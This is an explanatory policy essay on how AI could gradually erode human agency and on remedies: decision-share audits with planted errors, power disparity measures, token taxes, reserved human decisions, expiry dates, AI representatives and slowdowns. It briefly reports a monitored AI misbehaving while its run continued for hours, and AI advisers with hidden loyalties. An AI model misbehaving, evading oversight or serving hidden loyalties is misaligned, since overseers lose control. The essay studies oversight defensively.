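Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher, warns in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that a loss of human agency may not be clear or dramatic. Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators that could reveal it early. In the economy, these include the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI and how much money AI spends without supervision. In culture, they include how much popular content AI creates and how often people form close relationships with it. For the state, they include AI's role in law, policy and the security forces, whether elections still change outcomes, and the complexity of new laws, which is a rough sign of whether people can understand them.

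The share of major decisions made by AI is the most direct of these measures. To compute it for a government department, auditors could list every decision in a year that committed more than $10 million or changed somebody's legal rights, and then determine who actually made each one. Signatures alone would not show this, because an official may approve whatever an AI proposes. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests sending overseers examples that they should reject and counting how many they miss.

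Suppose the department makes 200 major decisions. AI makes 20 of them alone, and officials approve its proposals in the other 180, so AI's formal share is 10%. The auditors then secretly add some flawed proposals, and officials reject only 30% of them. If officials are no more careful with real proposals, AI in effect settles about 126 of the 180. Adding the 20 it makes alone brings its share to 73%.

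Tests like this are already used in airport security. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays to see how often the screeners notice them (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*).

No government publishes AI's share of its major decisions. The nearest data come from AI companies and cover only their own research. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% six months earlier. "Leads" means that AI does most of a task after a broad request, while people supervise, correct and approve the work. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. AI agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform produce 50 to 100 million transcripts each week. Automated monitors screen the transcripts, and people then check about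 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of how many planted errors human reviewers like these catch.

The indicator could understate or overstate human influence. If AI writes all of a company's code, the programmers may have more power to build what they want. But officials could make every decision and still have little influence, for example if an AI discards ten plans for a new road and shows ministers only the two it ranks highest. Reviewers may also be more careful than usual if they suspect that errors have been planted to test them. A commenter on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* adds that planted errors don't reveal other failures, such as officials noticing a problem but not acting because they fear liability.

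Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, measure which groups have the power to decide. They call a group decisive if it can settle the outcome, and minimal if losing any one member would end that power. In a five-person council that decides by majority, any three councillors are a minimal decisive group. If the council gives votes to three AI systems, a majority becomes five out of eight. The AI systems can then win with the support of two councillors, while the councillors must all agree to win without AI. In the model's end state, a single minimal group decides everything.

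This measure also detects rule by a few people. AI's share of decisions would miss it, because that share would be zero under a dictator who made every decision personally. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes a composite measure of how power is shifting among the groups that build AI, use it or live with its effects. Neither measure shows whether people could take decisions back from AI, so Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to check whether they could restore human decision-making.

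### Who controls the money

Governments could support people without jobs in several ways, which differ in who could cut the payments off.

| Proposal | Who controls the payments | Who can stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | The government or parliament that sets the amount | The same government or parliament |
| Public wealth fund | Managers invest the money, and politicians set the rules for paying it out | Politicians who change the rules or spend the fund |
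| Individually held capital | Each owner, though company directors set the dividends | Directors, or a state that confiscates shares or stops enforcing ownership |
| Token tax | The government that collects the tax | That government, AI companies that avoid the tax, or a foreign power that threatens retaliation |

A basic income could continue after human labour loses its value, but it wouldn't by itself give people more influence. It might help them use the influence they already have, since someone who doesn't fear losing a job has more time and freedom to campaign. A government that no longer needed people's support could still cut the payment.

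Alaska shows that a public fund doesn't remove this problem. Since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money, and each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The state's supreme court ruled that the dividend needs political approval every year, like other spending. Alaskans could defend their income because their votes still counted. Walker abandoned his re-election campaign in 2018, and the winner had promised larger dividends.

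A fund could give people influence if it held voting shares and citizens decided how it voted. In countries where a company needs a three-quarters majority to change its constitution, a fund with 30% of the votes could block such a change. Politicians would have to let citizens instruct the fund directly, or the votes would only make the government stronger.

Capital that people own individually is harder for a government to withhold from one critic. The United States is putting $1,000 into an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At a return of 7% a year, this would grow to about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday, far too little to live on. Larger grants would provide an income but perhaps not much influence, because fund managers usually cast the votes that come with shares in an index fund, and some companies give their founders extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg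 has a majority of the votes at Meta with less than 15% of its shares. Even owners who can vote may struggle to supervise firms run by AI.

In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose taxing the use of AI. Providers often charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. With a 10% tax, a provider that billed a household $20 would owe $2 to the government of the country where the household used the service. Argentina could therefore tax an American provider when people in Argentina use its model. Businesses that buy AI to produce something else would not pay the tax, and neither would providers with revenue below a set threshold.

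The companies that run the computers would check how many tokens a provider had sold. If they couldn't check this, they would charge a standard amount based on average use, as Norway has done with oil companies. The last resort would be to inspect the model itself. Irwin and colleagues concede that the first two methods still need technical work, and that a company could avoid these checks by running its own copy of an open model.

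They prefer this to a tax on computation, because a provider whose model became twice as efficient would owe half as much for the same work. But their tax is a percentage of the price, so it has a similar weakness. If the provider passes the saving on to customers by halving the price, the tax also halves.

The token tax is meant for an economy where wages have shrunk but people are still the main consumers. If AI-run firms mostly traded with one another, the tax would not cover those sales. Irwin and colleagues set this later stage aside because it occurs only in the most extreme forecasts, but people would depend most on the revenue then. The tax might also raise too little. If households spent a fifth of GDP on taxed AI services, a 10% tax would raise only 2% of GDP.

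Other countries could also block the tax. When European countries taxed digital services, the United States threatened tariffs. Irwin and colleagues think a coalition such as the European Union could resist this pressure better than one country could. Even then, the tax would give governments revenue without giving citizens any influence over how it is spent. A government funded this way would, like an oil state, have less reason to listen to its citizens.

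### Decisions that only people may make

Laws could reserve some decisions for people even if the economy no longer needed them. Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum levels of human participation in government, the armed forces and critical infrastructure. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to list the decisions they will never delegate to AI, such as approving a large training run or shutting down AI agents, and to report every case in which an AI made one anyway.

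People can keep these decisions without doing all the work themselves. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) distinguished between how much work an AI should do and who should make the important choices. A minister could let AI compare a thousand sites for a power station but choose the site herself. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* says that an identifiable person must have authority over decisions made with AI, and that citizens must be able to see enough to contest them.

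Such rules would give people influence only if the people in charge used their own judgement and had time to act on it. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an AI's misbehaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Delays would be worse if there were many warnings. A company that had 5,000 to review and could review 50 a week would need almost two years.

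Keeping people involved could put a company at a very large competitive disadvantage. Anthropic says that its AI sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for people. Halving the wait would shorten a ten-hour session to six hours, and removing people entirely would shorten it to two. The first change makes the work two-thirds faster, while the second then triples its speed, so the pressure to remove people grows as they do less. A company that kept them would probably need its main competitors to do the same, or a government to require it of all of them.

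A country could require elected politicians, rather than AI, to decide on taxes, criminal law and constitutional changes, and it would not need other countries to agree. Laws would take longer to pass, but few countries would lose a war or lose business to other countries because their parliament spent three months on a tax bill.

### People in command of armed force

Human soldiers and police can refuse orders, so laws that keep them in command could preserve human influence even after the economy stops needing workers. But armies compete directly, which makes such laws hard to maintain. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, expect military leaders to conclude that faster and cheaper AI should replace human operators, and that refusing to replace them would seem irresponsible.

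One proposal is that each country should insist that its adversaries keep people in control, for its own safety and without having to trust those people. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles because its satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

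One careful officer may be enough to prevent an accidental war, but a law to protect citizens from their own government would have to require many people to take part, any of whom could refuse.

An international agreement would also be hard to verify. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz say no comparable method exists for AI. Inspectors might see an officer beside a launch button but not know whether the weapon could fire without him, and a software update could remove his control after they left. The leaders of the United States and China said in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no inspections. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, New START, expired in February 2026.

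Keeping domestic police human would be easier than keeping armies human. Police don't fight foreign armies, so a country could do this alone, and the main cost would be higher wages. It would also protect the people most likely to challenge the government, though the government could still use an automated army against them unless the law kept that army out of domestic politics.

### Expiry dates and regular practice

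A parliament could give an AI system authority for five years, after which people would take over unless parliament voted to renew that authority. This would not depend on the value of human labour, and a country could adopt it without other countries' agreement. Suppliers would face uncertainty, and keeping an alternative ready would cost money.

Powers granted with an expiry date are often renewed. The US Congress gave the government a surveillance power known as Section 702 in 2008, then renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Another surveillance provision, the expanded form of Section 215, lapsed in 2020 after Congress failed to agree on an extension, but the government could manage without it. A city that had forgotten how to write a budget without its AI would have to renew the system's authority however badly it had performed.

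Expiry dates therefore need to be combined with regular practice. The city could have its own staff write one budget in five without AI. The US Naval Academy did something similar when it resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. The aim is for people to keep enough skill to work without AI for a while and to judge whether it is working well, even if they never match it.

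A model described by MIT gives another reason to practise. People who learn for themselves also add to shared knowledge. Very accurate AI gives each person less reason to learn, so shared knowledge can shrink past a tipping point, even though each person benefits from the AI's answers. In the model, moderately accurate AI can leave society better off than very accurate AI. This supports paying some people to keep learning about things AI can already answer questions about, though it would be a poor reason to make medical AI less accurate.

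If staff spent a tenth of their time practising their work without AI, and were five times as productive with it, the organisation would lose about 8% of its output. A public office could accept this if taxpayers agreed. A private firm might lose customers unless its competitors had to practise too, so governments would probably have to require practice across an industry or pay for it. Practice protects human influence only if the people who have the skills are allowed to use them to overrule the AI.

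### An AI representative for everyone

Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that can argue for people's interests at the speed of other AI systems. A retired nurse with shares in ten thousand companies can't study each one, but her delegate could read every report and vote as she would want. It could also object to planning decisions, or find a million other people who share her concerns and help them draft a law.

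Giving each person an AI representative would provide influence rather than income, and it would restrict businesses less than reserving decisions for humans would. It could work even if human labour were no longer needed, but only if people still had rights or assets for the representative to use. Someone with no shares, savings or effective vote has little to bargain with, however capable their representative is.

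People would also need AI representatives roughly as capable as their opponents' systems. A citizen with one ordinary model would be at a disadvantage against a ministry using ten thousand copies of a better one. Giving everyone a strong model would require a lot of computing, and whoever paid for it might demand influence over what the models said. A government could, for example, require every representative to put the law before its user's wishes, and then make protest illegal.

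Competition among several suppliers of AI advisers would reduce this danger, especially if people could move their records between suppliers and independent inspectors could test the advisers for hidden loyalties. AI companies would have to allow these transfers and inspections, or governments would have to require them to. Governments would also have to tolerate advisers that helped citizens oppose them, so these rights are best established while citizens still have enough power to insist on them.

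### Buying time

Slowing AI development would give people more time to build the other protections while their work still gave them bargaining power, though it would not provide income or influence by itself. If AI took ten years to replace most office workers, a country with elections every five years would normally have two chances to respond. If it took two years, most of those workers might lose their jobs before the next election. Workers could also use the extra time to demand lasting rights, such as voting shares or a constitutional limit on automated policing.

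Slowing AI development would help little if nobody used the extra time. A limit on training more powerful models would also leave companies and governments free to delegate more decisions to the models they already had. A slowdown might therefore have to cover the use of AI in the most important institutions, as well as research, to protect human influence.

One drawback of a slowdown is that the benefits of AI would arrive later. About 60 million people die each year. If, as an illustration, advanced AI could prevent one death in ten, each year of delay would mean about 6 million preventable deaths. A slowdown would need to reduce the danger enough to justify a loss of this kind. Governments could try to limit the loss by allowing medical uses to continue.

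A slowdown would also need much of the coordination it is meant to protect. The leading companies and countries would have to trust one another or accept inspections, and an authority strong enough to stop every large data centre might be hard to control. This objection is serious, but it is also a reason not to wait. If governments can't agree while a few companies lead and people still run the ministries, they will probably find it harder to agree once AI systems run them.

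In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". The same month, President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*. An agreement that would bind the two companies' competitors is therefore still a long way off.

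### Laws and agreements in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override their outputs and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign this oversight to competent people. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and access to public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other safety laws already cover.

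The stated purpose of this oversight is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It could help someone whom an AI wrongly denies a benefit, and it may preserve some human skill and authority, but it does little to prevent the loss of collective influence. The Act excludes military AI, and its list of high-risk uses doesn't generally cover drafting laws or writing a city's budget, so a country could obey every oversight rule and still let AI advisers set its direction.

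The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is weaker. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. These measures could help prevent accidents and misuse, including some cases where a company loses control of its own AI. They don't give the public a vote on what the companies build, and they don't protect people's influence if the AI works as its owners intend.

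American state laws also focus on catastrophic accidents and misuse. California requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, and New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. Pistillo and colleagues propose adding information about delegated decisions to the reports that such laws require. Outsiders could then see which decisions people still make in the companies automating fastest, which would be a modest but useful step towards measuring human influence. Two proposed federal laws, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would give cabinet members emergency powers over dangerous AI. These powers might help stop a runaway system, but they would belong to the executive rather than to citizens.
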